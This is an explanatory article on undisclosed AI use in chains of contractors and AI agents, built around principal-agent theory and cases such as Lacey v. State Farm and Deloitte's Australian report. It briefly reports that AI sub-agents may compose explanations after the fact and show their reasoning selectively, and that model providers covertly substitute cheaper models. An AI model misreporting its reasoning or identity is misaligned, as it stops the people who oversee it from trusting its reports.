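# Undisclosed AI use in chains of contractors and AI agents

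## What a delegation chain is and what the party at its top can see

Undisclosed AI use is the use of artificial intelligence in a piece of work without telling the party that ordered it. The term applies whether the client forbade AI or would have readily accepted it. When the client and the worker deal with each other directly, disclosure is a matter of honesty, and the client can at least ask. However, much paid work passes through several parties before anyone does it. A client hires a firm, the firm hires another, and the person who finally receives the task may give part of it to an AI system. This series of handovers is a delegation chain, and each handover is a link (technical papers call it a hop).

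In an invented example, a transport ministry wants to know whether subsidised bus routes help people in villages find jobs, and it hires a consultancy to write a report. Nobody at the consultancy has time to go through the earlier research, so it hires a small research firm to write the chapter on it. The research firm hires a freelancer to read eighty studies and enter the method and main result of each in a table. The freelancer pastes the studies into a chatbot, corrects what looks wrong in the output and sends the table back. The research firm turns the table into a chapter, the consultancy puts the chapter into its report, and the ministry receives a document with the consultancy's name on the cover.

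The ministry is the principal, the party for whom the work is ultimately done. The consultancy, which contracts directly with the principal, is the prime contractor. The research firm and the freelancer are subcontractors because they do part of the work and have no contract with the ministry. The subcontracting part of the US government's purchasing rules, published as *FAR Overhaul*, defines the term just as broadly, as any supplier or firm that provides goods or services to a prime contractor or another subcontractor. The ministry's chain has four links. The first three are contracts to work on the report, and the fourth is the freelancer giving the studies to the chatbot.

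### One contract at the top

The ministry has a contract only with the consultancy. Under the contract law rule of privity, a contract creates rights and duties only for the parties to it. Statutes have made some exceptions, but the rule still broadly describes the ministry's position. The ministry can ask the consultancy for drafts, working papers or the origin of a strange figure, but it has no such claim on the research firm. Nor would the freelancer owe the ministry an answer if it found out who they were and called them. Even if the consultancy has repeated the ministry's terms in its contract with the research firm, as a flow-down clause would require, normally only the consultancy can enforce them.

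Principals often prefer to deal only with the contractor they hired, because that one party then answers for everything. A client who gives orders further down the chain may share the blame. In GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010), a review of six large weapon programmes by the US Congress's audit office, officials said they kept away from subcontractors because direct instructions might make the government liable. This limited what the government could see. The prime contractors generally decided what their progress reports would include about subcontractors, and government inspectors had no access to the plants of two subcontractors responsible for critical components. The prime contractors had a good view of the firms they had hired, but they admitted that the suppliers below those firms were hard to manage. The American rules are meant to keep officials at this distance. Under *FAR Overhaul*,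 an official must not consent to a subcontract that would oblige the official to deal directly with the subcontractor.

The parties in the middle of a chain have their own reasons to limit what the party at the top can see. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a chain in which A hires B and B hires C, where each may be a person or a machine. A may be unable to monitor C because they have no agreement that provides for it. B may also not want A to know who its supplier is. The consultancy, for example, could reasonably fear that if the ministry knew the research firm's name, it would hire the firm directly next time.

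Information also goes missing on the way down the chain. In *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026) study a short chain in which a client instructs a wealth manager and the manager instructs an AI system. The system learns only what the manager passes on about the client, and the client may not have told the manager everything. Either person can leave something out deliberately, or because they are uncertain or imprecise. In the study's simulation, a system that followed its instructions exactly still broke the client's liquidity requirement in two of eight constructed decisions, because the instructions had left out the client's liabilities.

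The ministry's chain has two such middlemen. If the ministry told the consultancy that nobody should put unpublished studies into a chatbot, the freelancer may well break that instruction without hearing of it.

### Hidden action and hidden information

Economists have long studied this sort of ignorance as the principal-agent problem. In their terms, an "agent" is anyone who acts for somebody else, and a "principal" is whoever hires that agent. Each link in the chain therefore has its own principal. The ministry is the consultancy's principal, and the research firm is the freelancer's. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) divides the problem into hidden action and hidden information.

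Hidden action means that the principal can neither observe what the agent does nor infer it from the result, which usually also depends on luck and circumstance. Arrow describes the outcome as a random variable whose distribution depends on the agent's action. Diligence makes a good outcome more likely but does not guarantee it, and a good outcome can also follow neglect. Arrow's example is a physician, whose patient cannot check whether the treatment was as diligent as it could have been.

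Hidden information means that the agent has observed something the principal has not, and uses it in deciding what to do. The principal may see the action and still be unable to tell whether it was the right one. Textbooks often call hidden action moral hazard and hidden information adverse selection. Arrow thought these terms, which come from insurance, fit only special cases. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses adverse selection for what the agent already knows about itself when it is hired, and moral hazard for what it does afterwards.

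Undisclosed AI use obviously involves hidden action. The ministry sees, at most, a table of eighty studies, which someone could have produced by reading for two weeks or by using a chatbot for an afternoon. A wrong figure in one row does not show which method was used, since tired human readers also copy figures wrongly.

There is a less obvious side to it, which Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, set out formally. The classical theory mostly asks how hard the agent works. An agent with language models at its disposal (the text-producing programs behind chatbots) also chooses which tool to work with, and the principal sees neither choice. In their model the quality of the output is

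q = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where x is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes and that the agent pays for. M is the highest quality that the chosen model can reach on such tasks, and k sets how fast it approaches that ceiling. Extra tokens help a lot at first and then hardly at all.

In an invented example, a cheap model has a quality ceiling of 80, an expensive one has a ceiling of 95, and both have the same k. The principal receives work of quality 76, which is 80% of the expensive model's ceiling and 95% of the cheap one's. The cheap model needs a little under twice as many tokens to reach that quality, so the agent saves money by using it if each token costs half as much or less. In Arrow's account, chance hides the agent's action. Here chance plays no part, but the principal still can't tell from the quality which model the agent used, because both can produce the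 same result.

Sreenivas and Larson's principal is nevertheless better informed than the ministry. It knows which models are available and what they cost, so it can calculate which one the agent will prefer at a given rate of pay. Typically, the agent uses the cheap model until its share of the work's value passes a threshold, then switches to the expensive one. The ministry doesn't know the options, and may believe that the only choice was between a careful human reader and a careless one. Because every party in a chain keeps a margin, a smaller share reaches the bottom, which by the same logic favours the cheaper tool.

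The hidden information is what the freelancer knows about the table, such as which rows the chatbot filled in, which of those someone checked against the original study, and perhaps that the chatbot had trouble with scanned pages. Some of it predates the job. A freelancer who cannot read statistical tables without help knows this when accepting the work, but the research firm does not.

Disclosing in the report that AI helped with the literature table would more or less end the hidden action. Most of the hidden information would remain, because the ministry still could not tell which rows had been checked.

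The ministry can be misinformed even if some parties in the chain are honest. If the freelancer doesn't tell the research firm about using AI, the firm may have nothing to report to the consultancy, which can then assure the ministry in good faith that people did all the work.

### Four kinds of AI use

People who talk about "hidden AI" often mean different things by it. The ministry's chain can hold at least four.

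When AI use is permitted and disclosed, the research firm allows chatbots and the freelancer sends a note with the table explaining what the chatbot did. Some of the freelancers interviewed for *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) work this way, and mention AI in their proposals, their contracts or a note with the finished work. The research firm then knows about the chatbot, but if it files the note and sends on only the chapter, neither the consultancy nor the ministry knows. Disclosure reaches the ministry only if every party along the chain passes it on.

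Permitted but unmentioned use occurs when the freelancer is allowed to use a chatbot, does so, and says nothing because nobody asked. This breaks no rule, but everyone further up the chain will read the table as human work. Often the freelancer is only guessing that AI use is permitted. One freelancer told Hwang and colleagues that a client who says nothing about AI has given "a silent 'yes'", though such a client may never have considered the question.

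The word "undisclosed" tends to bring to mind forbidden and hidden use, where the contract rules out AI and the freelancer uses it anyway and keeps quiet. The ban itself adds a motive for silence. Workers in the same study reasoned that disclosing AI use under a ban would only confirm the misconduct. The line between forbidden and permitted use can still be unclear, since some of the clients' "no AI" policies turned out to allow it for drafting or administrative tasks. The ministry can't tell forbidden and hidden use from permitted but unmentioned use, because in both cases it receives a table with no note about AI.

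A swapped model is a different problem, because everyone may have been open about using AI. Suppose the ministry's terms allow only one named model, which its experts have examined. The freelancer buys access to that model from a cheap reseller, but the reseller runs a smaller one instead. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes this as model substitution, in which a provider covertly runs a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. Providers usually do this to cut computing costs, though they may also reroute requests when the advertised model is overloaded.

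*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "model provenance integrity" for the match between the model a service advertises and the model that answers. A swap breaks this match, and the user cannot directly verify it. The paper uses "deceptive model claim" for cases where a service sells one model but its answers carry the fingerprint of another, though the term does not establish what the operator intended. If the service swapped models in the ministry's chain, the freelancer would be deceived too. An honest freelancer would report the advertised model, the research firm and the consultancy would pass the name on accurately, and the ministry would receive a false statement that nobody it could name had reason to doubt.

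### AI agents at any link

The chatbot in the example is at the bottom of the chain and does one thing at a time, while the freelancer decides what comes next. An AI agent needs less direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, adapts as it works through several uncertain steps, and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. Its examples of such actions include creating files, doing things on the web and "delegating tasks to other agents". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users often state the goal in ordinary language, and the agent has tools such as a memory, a web browser and an interface for operating a computer. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses the broader term "agentic AI" where several agents coordinate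 and divide up a larger task. An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that runs it and can be held to account for it.

An agent could take the freelancer's place, fetching the eighty studies and returning the table, or it could work higher up the chain. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish delegation from a human to an AI, from an AI to another AI, and from an AI to a human, and the ministry's chain could include all three. The research firm might run an agent that splits the eighty studies into batches, gives some to other agents and hires a freelancer for the ones in Hungarian. That freelancer would be working for an AI agent, and might use a chatbot without telling the agent.

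An AI agent that delegates work to another AI agent still cannot see everything the other does. Rauba and colleagues consider a supervisor agent that hands out subtasks and combines the answers, which makes it the principal in the economists' sense. The supervisor does not automatically see the text a sub-agent is working from, and it cannot work out how the sub-agent makes decisions from the billions of numbers that make up a large language model. The sub-agent may explain its result, but often it composes the explanation afterwards and shows its actual reasoning selectively or not at all. The supervisor would therefore know about as much about a sub-agent's work on a batch of studies as the research firm knew about the freelancer's.

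Agents can also add links to a chain while the work is under way. In the original example, the chain was complete once the freelancer had opened the chatbot, and somebody with access to all the contracts could have mapped it. Tomašev and colleagues allow for an agent whose whole assignment is to identify subtasks and find others to do them. The research firm that started such a chain may not know how many links it has.

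## Three cases of undisclosed AI work that passed unchecked

The ministry in the invented example never finds out about the chatbot, but in three real cases from 2025 the AI use was discovered. Sworn statements, released letters and a freelancer's admission show how the material moved along each chain. It ended up in a legal brief, a newspaper supplement and a government report, all of which cited works that do not exist. AI systems are prone to inventing such references, an error usually called hallucination. Each document had passed through the hands of people who could have looked up the cited works in a few minutes.

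### Lacey v. State Farm

Jacquelyn Lacey was suing her insurer, State Farm, in federal court in California. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented her together. In April 2025 the two sides were arguing over which internal documents State Farm could withhold. Michael Wilner, a retired judge handling the dispute as the court's special master, asked each side for a short additional brief.

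A senior lawyer at Ellis George, busy preparing for another trial, collected case law for the brief with Google's Gemini and two AI research tools made for lawyers. The lawyer emailed the resulting outline to K&L Gates without mentioning AI, and nobody there asked about it. A K&L Gates associate wrote the brief and verified the cases from their own research, but not those in the outline. The associate had once worked at Ellis George and assumed that somebody there had already checked the outline's cases. A K&L Gates partner read the draft but did not check the citations, assuming that Ellis George would do so before filing. The senior lawyer assumed that whoever drafted the brief would check them.

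K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools unless they had completed training on them, and the lawyers working on this brief had no access. But these rules covered only what the firm's own lawyers did, and the AI research arrived by email from a trusted colleague outside the firm.

Wilner found some of the cited decisions persuasive and went to read them. One did not seem to exist, and a long quotation did not appear in the decision it was attributed to. He asked the lawyers about both that afternoon. About two hours later they filed a version without them, and the associate said the references had gone in by accident. The new version still contained roughly half a dozen AI errors, and nobody had mentioned AI. The person who wrote the outline explained where the research had come from only after Wilner demanded sworn statements. By Wilner's count, about nine of the brief's 27 legal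 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the decisions did not exist.

Wilner held both firms responsible for what he called "a collective debacle". Ellis George had passed on AI research without a warning, K&L Gates had not checked it, and the half-corrected second filing was perhaps the worst part. He punished no individual lawyer but ordered the firms to pay $31,100 between them, $26,100 for the cost of his own work and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal fees. He also threw out the brief and refused Lacey the documents she had asked for, though he acknowledged that she had done nothing wrong. Lacey owed none of the money.

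The firms were co-counsel, so neither was strictly the other's subcontractor. The AI user was the most senior lawyer on the team, whereas the AI user in the ministry's chain was the freelancer at the bottom. This seniority may have made checking less likely, since both K&L Gates lawyers said they had trusted the outline because of who sent it.

It is not settled whether the party that receives such material should be penalized for it. In a later Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct by filing a brief that cited authorities AI had made up. The judge sanctioned only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but still accepted responsibility for its errors.

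### The "Heat Index" supplement

The second case involves a true subcontractor. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times*, *The Philadelphia Inquirer* and a few other newspapers ran a summer supplement called "Heat Index". They got it from King Features, a syndicate that sells comics and articles to newspapers, which had got it from a freelancer, Marco Buscaglia. The newspapers were the principals, King Features was the prime contractor, and Buscaglia was the subcontractor.

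According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025), Buscaglia relied on AI to assemble the package in February and did not tell the syndicate, King Features, which had a strict policy against this. The newspaper had one too, and its editor called the AI content "a serious breach". The supplement had the *Inquirer*'s name on the cover but reached readers without any involvement from the newsroom.

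Ten of the 15 books on the summer reading list in a *Chicago Sun-Times* supplement did not exist. Most of the invented books were believable because their supposed authors were real and the plots suited them. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* (2025) describes a climate novel credited to Isabel Allende and a thriller about a conscious AI credited to Andy Weir, who wrote *The Martian*. An article on hammocks elsewhere in the supplement included journal references that nobody could verify.

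In the three months or so between the writing and the printing, nobody at the syndicate or the newspapers seems to have searched a catalogue for any of the ten titles, which would have exposed the problem. A newspaper buys a finished supplement so that its own staff don't have to produce one, and checking every article would use up part of the saving. It could also reasonably suppose that the syndicate, which had supplied it for decades, did its own checking.

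The list drew attention on social media after the *Sun-Times* printed it, and Buscaglia admitted the AI use when 404 Media asked. King Features said it would no longer work with him. The newspapers had to explain themselves to their readers, and the *Inquirer* promised to look for better ways of vetting supplements. Buscaglia regretted that other people would be judged "for the shoddy job I did". The syndicate sold the same pages to several newspapers, so one freelancer's work reached all of them at once, whereas a piece of AI work in the ministry's chain reaches only one client.

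### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The third case began in December 2024, when Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which applies automated penalties to people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000. No subcontractor appears in the record, so this chain is the shortest of the three, running from the department to Deloitte and then to Deloitte's AI tools.

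The department knew about some of the AI use. Deloitte had proposed using generative AI and listed the risks and safeguards. After an internal assessment, the department agreed to a set of tools built on ChatGPT for analysing the system's code. The tools ran in the space the department rents on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

In a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte described a separate use of AI. Shortly before delivering the report, Deloitte staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, for what the letter called publishing tasks: shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the report's citations. The client had examined and approved the use of AI for the code, but did not know about this second use.

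The report appeared on the department's website in July. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, noticed that it cited a book by a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and it sounded outside her field. Rudge found up to 20 errors in the report, including an invented quotation from a federal judge, and alerted the media (Associated Press, 2025). The department received a journalist's questions on 22 August and asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day.

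According to letters released by Deloitte's client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), Deloitte's staff first apologised and blamed the errors on poorly transcribed citations and references. Then, in its letter of 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that AI tools had produced errors in the citations, and that it had already told its client the cause. The client's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, replied that "at no point" had anyone told her department this, and asked Deloitte to correct the statement. Her department had learned the cause from the letter to the Department of Finance, after the errors were already public. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that Deloitte corrected the statement. Rishniw's letter also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

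In public, neither side would say whether AI was to blame. Deloitte did not respond when the Associated Press asked, and a spokesman for the department declined to answer the same question in *Deloitte AI report* (2025). In the released letters, however, Deloitte wrote that its investigation had "confirmed" that the tools produced the citation errors, though Rishniw said more cautiously that they had likely contributed. AI probably caused the invented quotation too, but Deloitte was less explicit about it. Deloitte admitted that AI had shortened the summary of that court case, and later that the summary contained errors, but did not say that the shortening had caused them.

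The formatting explanation also fits some errors better than others. Crawford had published blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books, so a tool used to complete the citations could well have turned the posts into books. But the report also cited an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney, under a false title, to support advice on modular software design. The real article is about automation and conditions in social security. A tool that only tidied footnotes would not have chosen that source for that point. Rudge suspected that the report's writers had cited academic work without reading it, which people can do with or without AI.

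Deloitte delivered a corrected report on 26 September. It fixed the citations and the court summary, and added a note on AI to the sections on method. The note disclosed the use of the approved GPT-4o tools on the department's own cloud. Deloitte's covering letter listed the changes but did not mention disclosing the AI use that had produced the false citations. Readers of the new version would naturally have attributed the errors to the wrong tools. One critic quoted in *Deloitte AI report* objected that an AI had done "the core analysis" and that this was originally undisclosed. The client had been told, although the public had not.

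Rishniw demanded that Deloitte repay the contract's final instalment of A$97,587.11. A department spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract price. The department kept the report and its recommendations. In October Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Six weeks earlier it had told the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed MyAssist's output and missed some of the errors. Deloitte may face further consequences, since the Department of Finance was reviewing its place on the list of approved suppliers in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

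Deloitte had a similar problem in Canada. Newfoundland and Labrador paid it C$1.6 million for a health staffing plan, and a local news outlet found that the plan had at least four citations to works that do not exist, according to Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that several of the fake studies carried the names of real researchers. Outsiders, rather than the client, again exposed the references.

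### An expert report with a lawyer's citations

In LeDoux v. Outliers, decided in 2026 by a federal court in Tacoma, Washington, false citations generated by AI reached the court in expert witnesses' reports. The plaintiff's lawyer had hired the experts, whose reports are supposed to give the court an independent opinion. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that the lawyer eventually conceded a role in preparing them. The lawyer claimed not to understand how to use the two AI tools that produced the false citations, and the experts apparently did not verify the citations.

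In this chain, the lawyer was between the plaintiff and the experts. The lawyer passed AI citations to the experts, who returned them under their own names. In August the court excluded one expert's report as unreliable because of those citations. Without the report, the plaintiff did not have enough evidence to go to trial, and the court dismissed the claims for good. The outcome was worse than for Lacey, who had lost a motion over her lawyers' use of AI.

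### What the cases share, and why they are the ones we know about

Most of the organisations in the three main cases had a rule about AI. King Features and the *Inquirer* had policies against using it for content, K&L Gates blocked its untrained lawyers from the tools, and Deloitte required its staff to tell clients. None of these rules came with a dependable check on the work. They depended on AI users to disclose what they had done, and the users didn't. The lawyer and the freelancer admitted it fairly quickly once somebody asked them directly. Deloitte also admitted it, but told the wrong department first.

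The next party up the chain did not find the errors in any of the three cases. A special master, newspaper readers and a university researcher found them, and none of these people had helped to produce the work or been paid to manage it. Each time, the AI use came to light because the work referred to something that did not exist. It is unusually easy to prove that a book does not exist, because anyone with a library catalogue can check without knowing who wrote the report or seeing a draft.

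Several large consultancies ran into trouble in 2026 over papers containing AI hallucinations. Moon (2026), in *A report on the benefits of AI*, reported that an investigation had found a KPMG paper on the benefits of AI to be full of them. The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes several PwC papers with the same problem, and Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, mentions as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies in a single Accenture paper. The PwC papers were public marketing material, so outsiders could check them. Much of the work passed along a delegation chain is confidential, so outsiders can't catch errors that remain because nobody in the chain checked.

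The known cases are therefore a biased sample. If the freelancer's chatbot in the ministry's chain had invented a study, somebody might eventually have looked for it. If it had copied the wrong result from a real study, only a reader who opened the paper and compared the figures would have noticed. If the table had been correct, it would have contained no errors to reveal the chatbot's use. Raconteur concludes from the scandals that professional firms probably use AI regularly to draft reports. That is plausible, but the scandals cannot show how regularly. They leave out undisclosed use that did no visible harm, so they make such use look rarer than it is and, very likely, more error-prone.

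Even in a known case, errors of this sort can go unnoticed. Wilner knew the law and was looking up decisions as he read, and he caught two of the roughly nine bad citations in a ten-page brief. He at first missed one of the nonexistent decisions, which came to light only when the lawyers checked every citation on his orders. Most of the other errors were wrong page numbers or inaccurate quotations from real cases, which a less careful reader would probably have missed. If AI tools stop inventing sources but still misread real ones, fewer cases will reach the newspapers, but the work will not necessarily be better.

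California's February 2025 bar exam, the test for new lawyers, is a partial exception because its flaws were not necessarily visible to a reader. The State Bar had asked ACS Ventures, the contractor that handled its exam statistics, to write questions on topics that its main supplier, Kaplan, had not covered. The contract did not restrict AI, and the State Bar later revealed that it had allowed the contractor to use ChatGPT, according to Daily Journal's *State Bar did not mention AI in contracts for February exam* (2025). The State Bar, as the client, was therefore the party that did not disclose the AI use. The state auditor criticized the agency for using the questions without proper disclosure, according to Daily Journal's *Audit faults State Bar for rushed February 2025 bar exam rollout* (2026).

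*The February 2025 Bar Exam* (California State Auditor, 2026) reports performance issues in 13 of the 29 questions written with AI, or 45%, compared with 16% of Kaplan's 117 questions and 15% of 54 questions from an older exam for first-year law students. AI may not be the only reason for the difference, since a statistics contractor was filling gaps in a rushed project. The figures also come from that contractor's own analysis. The comparison was possible only because many people had answered the same questions, and nobody can test a consultancy's report or a legal brief that way.

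## Why contractors do not say that they used AI

Several research teams have asked people whether they use AI at work without disclosing it. Their figures depend on respondents admitting something they may prefer to hide, and most respondents are employees rather than subcontractors at the end of a chain.

### How common silence is

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented AI-generated work as their own. KPMG, which promotes its own approach to trustworthy AI, paid for part of the research, but the university's team conducted it independently.

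The 57% figure combines hiding AI use with presenting AI output as one's own work. An employee who hands in an AI draft without comment is doing the latter, but may not be hiding anything if everyone in the office does the same. Only 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so many had no rule requiring them to mention their AI use.

A later American survey found less concealment. The polling firm Propeller Insights surveyed 2,037 working adults for WalkMe, which sells AI software to companies. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 32.5% admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% in 2025. The share who admitted pretending in a meeting to know about AI also fell, from 45.2% to 28.3%.

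The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so they don't show a fall from 57% to 32.5%. The fall within WalkMe's own survey is better evidence, but it doesn't show that more people disclose their AI use. WalkMe attributes the fall to workers becoming "more comfortable" with AI. People who think of a chatbot as ordinary office software may no longer feel that they are hiding something when they don't mention using one. WalkMe also sells a fix for the problem its survey describes, as Lichtenberg points out.

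Neither survey provides much evidence about subcontractors. An employee has a continuing relationship with one employer, who may have a policy on AI use. The freelancer in the ministry's chain is paid by the job and may never work for the research firm again. That could make the freelancer more or less tempted to stay silent about using AI, depending on how much they need the firm's good opinion.

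Interviews give a better idea of what people hide. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work. The AI company Anthropic had collected them by having its model Claude interview people recruited online. The amount of labour behind a piece of work came up in 38% of the interviews. In 82% of those cases, workers obscured it or let AI obscure it, and in under 6% they resisted this. People were much more protective of their personal style and of their ability to stand behind what they had written. A language model did most of the classification, but it agreed reasonably well with two human coders on a sample of 50 interviews.

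Van Nuenen and colleagues think this difference depends on what other people can notice. A colleague may spot an unfamiliar style or a false quotation, but missing effort leaves no trace. They mention consultants who openly showed their peers how they worked but hid from fixed-price clients how much time they saved. These consultants had an obvious reason to keep quiet, since a client who learns that a two-week job took an afternoon may well offer less for the next one.

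### What freelancers and their clients expect

The closest evidence on subcontractors comes from Hwang and colleagues, who studied people working through freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. They interviewed 41 freelancers, surveyed another 100, and asked 145 clients similar questions. They then asked 100 new freelancers what each of the clients' written AI policies allowed.

The most common practice, followed by 16 of the 41 interviewees (39%), was to disclose AI use only if the client asked. Another nine mentioned AI but stressed that it had only helped, eight decided case by case, and five always told the client at the start or on delivery. Only three said they would not disclose at all.

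Most of the freelancers thought AI was so common that mentioning it would be unnecessary or even awkward, like discussing with a boss which program to use for email. Fear was not the main reason they kept quiet. They also looked for permission in the terms of the job. One said that a client who wanted 500 spreadsheet tasks done by the following Wednesday had given "a clear green light for AI".

About 26% of the clients expected freelancers to bring up AI use unprompted, but under 9% of the freelancers said they would. More of the freelancers than the clients thought disclosure unnecessary (54% versus 41%). The two groups disagreed less about whether freelancers were allowed to use AI. About 78% of the clients said they allowed it and 66% of the freelancers believed they were allowed, a difference that could be due to chance. Some freelancers may therefore not be disclosing AI use that their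 clients would have accepted.

Freelancers and clients also disagreed about how visible AI use is. Most freelancers (63.5%) believed that clients could recognise it about 75% of the time by looking at the work. Clients rated their own ability at 3.11 on a five-point scale, barely above the midpoint, and the platforms gave them no detection tools. This misunderstanding helps explain why some freelancers take a client's silence as permission.

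Written policies helped less than one might hope. Each freelancer read one policy of every type, from no AI at all to full automation. Freelancers tended to think that restrictive policies allowed more AI use than the client intended, and that policies encouraging AI allowed less. This was partly because clients and freelancers disagreed about which tasks were "minor" and which were "major". Clients tended to call research major if it fed into an important deliverable such as a client report, but freelancers often called it minor if they used AI only to get feedback on their own work. By the clients' standard, the freelancer's table of eighty studies would be major.

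The freelancers were also more inclined to say nothing about AI use under a ban, when clients wanted to hear about any use, than under policies that allowed AI for some tasks. Under those more permissive policies, about half of the freelancers thought they should volunteer the information, though most of the clients didn't need it. These were stated intentions, and the people in the study mostly dealt with their clients directly. In a longer chain, a freelancer may have to guess what a client several links away wants.

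### What disclosure costs

Freelancers who expect a penalty for disclosing AI use have good reason to. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies with 4,956 participants, who repeatedly set lower pay for workers who had used AI than for workers who had not. Most of the scenarios were hypothetical, but the effect also appeared when participants decided the real pay of gig workers. It held across different tasks and kinds of worker, regardless of how good participants thought the output was.

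Participants cut pay because they thought the worker had put in less effort and contributed less of the central idea. Workers who did the core creative part of a task themselves recovered most of the lost pay, and contracts that ruled out a pay cut also reduced the penalty. A fixed fee might therefore protect a freelancer's income from the current job, but not from the next one.

A short disclosure may be especially harmful to the worker who makes it. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, told The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* that managers who get no details seem to assume that the AI took over the worker's part. In a chain, a freelancer may send a careful note about which rows the chatbot filled in, but the research firm may shorten it to "AI-assisted", and the consultancy will then assume that the chatbot did the freelancer's work.

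Disclosing AI use also reduces trust. *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed AI use were consistently trusted less than people who did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives some of the sizes. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that AI had helped with grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. Trust still fell when disclosure was mandatory, and when people added that AI had only done the proofreading or that a person had reviewed the output. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

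Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, looked for the reason. When people learned that AI had been used, they found the way of working less typical, then the worker less committed and the work less authentic, which lowered their trust. The reaction probably depends on the type of work. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) drew on 990 evaluations of texts and found the steepest declines for social and personal writing. Disclosure would presumably hurt a table of study results less than a letter of condolence.

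People who use AI themselves may still penalize others for using it. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI because they expected a human resources manager to mark them down for it. Some of these workers later judged 20 others from profiles showing each person's accuracy and AI use, and earned money for predicting who would do well. They also marked down the heavier AI users. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports that 1,215 participants rated employees who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than employees who had help from a coworker.

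Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when somebody else exposed a person's AI use than when that person disclosed it. A contractor who has used AI therefore does best if they say nothing and nobody finds out, less well if they disclose it, and worst if somebody else exposes them.

### When silence pays

This ranking gives a simple decision rule. Let d be what the contractor expects to lose by disclosing, L the loss if somebody else exposes the AI use, and q the chance that this happens. Silence costs qL on average, so a contractor who cares only about these losses should disclose if

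d < qL.

Suppose that disclosure would cost the freelancer 100 (a lower fee, say) and exposure would cost 800, because the research firm would refuse to pay and never hire them again. The freelancer then loses less on average by staying silent as long as q, the chance of exposure, is below 100/800, or 12.5%. At 10%, silence costs 80 on average, which is less than 100. At 20% it costs 160, so the freelancer should disclose. A freelancer who dislikes deceiving people would disclose at a lower q.

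The figures are invented, and nobody has measured d and L for a real subcontractor. The experiments support only the claim that L is larger than d. The rule depends on this claim, because if exposure did a subcontractor no more harm than disclosure, staying silent would never be the worse choice.

Hwang and colleagues' freelancers didn't expect most clients to mind AI use, which could explain why they stayed silent even if clients could spot it 75% of the time. If every client who spotted it imposed the full loss, silence would cost 0.75 × 800 = 600 on average, and everyone should disclose. But only about 14% of the clients discouraged AI entirely. If only they would impose the full loss and the others would impose none, silence would cost 0.75 × 0.14 × 800 = 84, which is again less than 100. One freelancer reasoned in much this way, saying "it's better to ask for forgiveness than permission".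 Another said that losing the payment for one job hardly matters once the next contract arrives, which amounts to saying that L is small.

A contractor may also struggle to learn from experience how large q is. Van Nuenen and colleagues describe the owner of a small handyman business who realised that the company's graphic designer was simply using AI. The owner neither confronted nor dismissed the designer, but began to write instructions as if for a chatbot and thought about cutting out "the middleman". The designer may still have believed that nobody had noticed.

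Extra links in the chain can raise or lower q. They add people who might notice the AI use. If three parties each had an independent 5% chance of exposing the freelancer, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and disclosure would be the better choice. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because each party may leave the checking to another.

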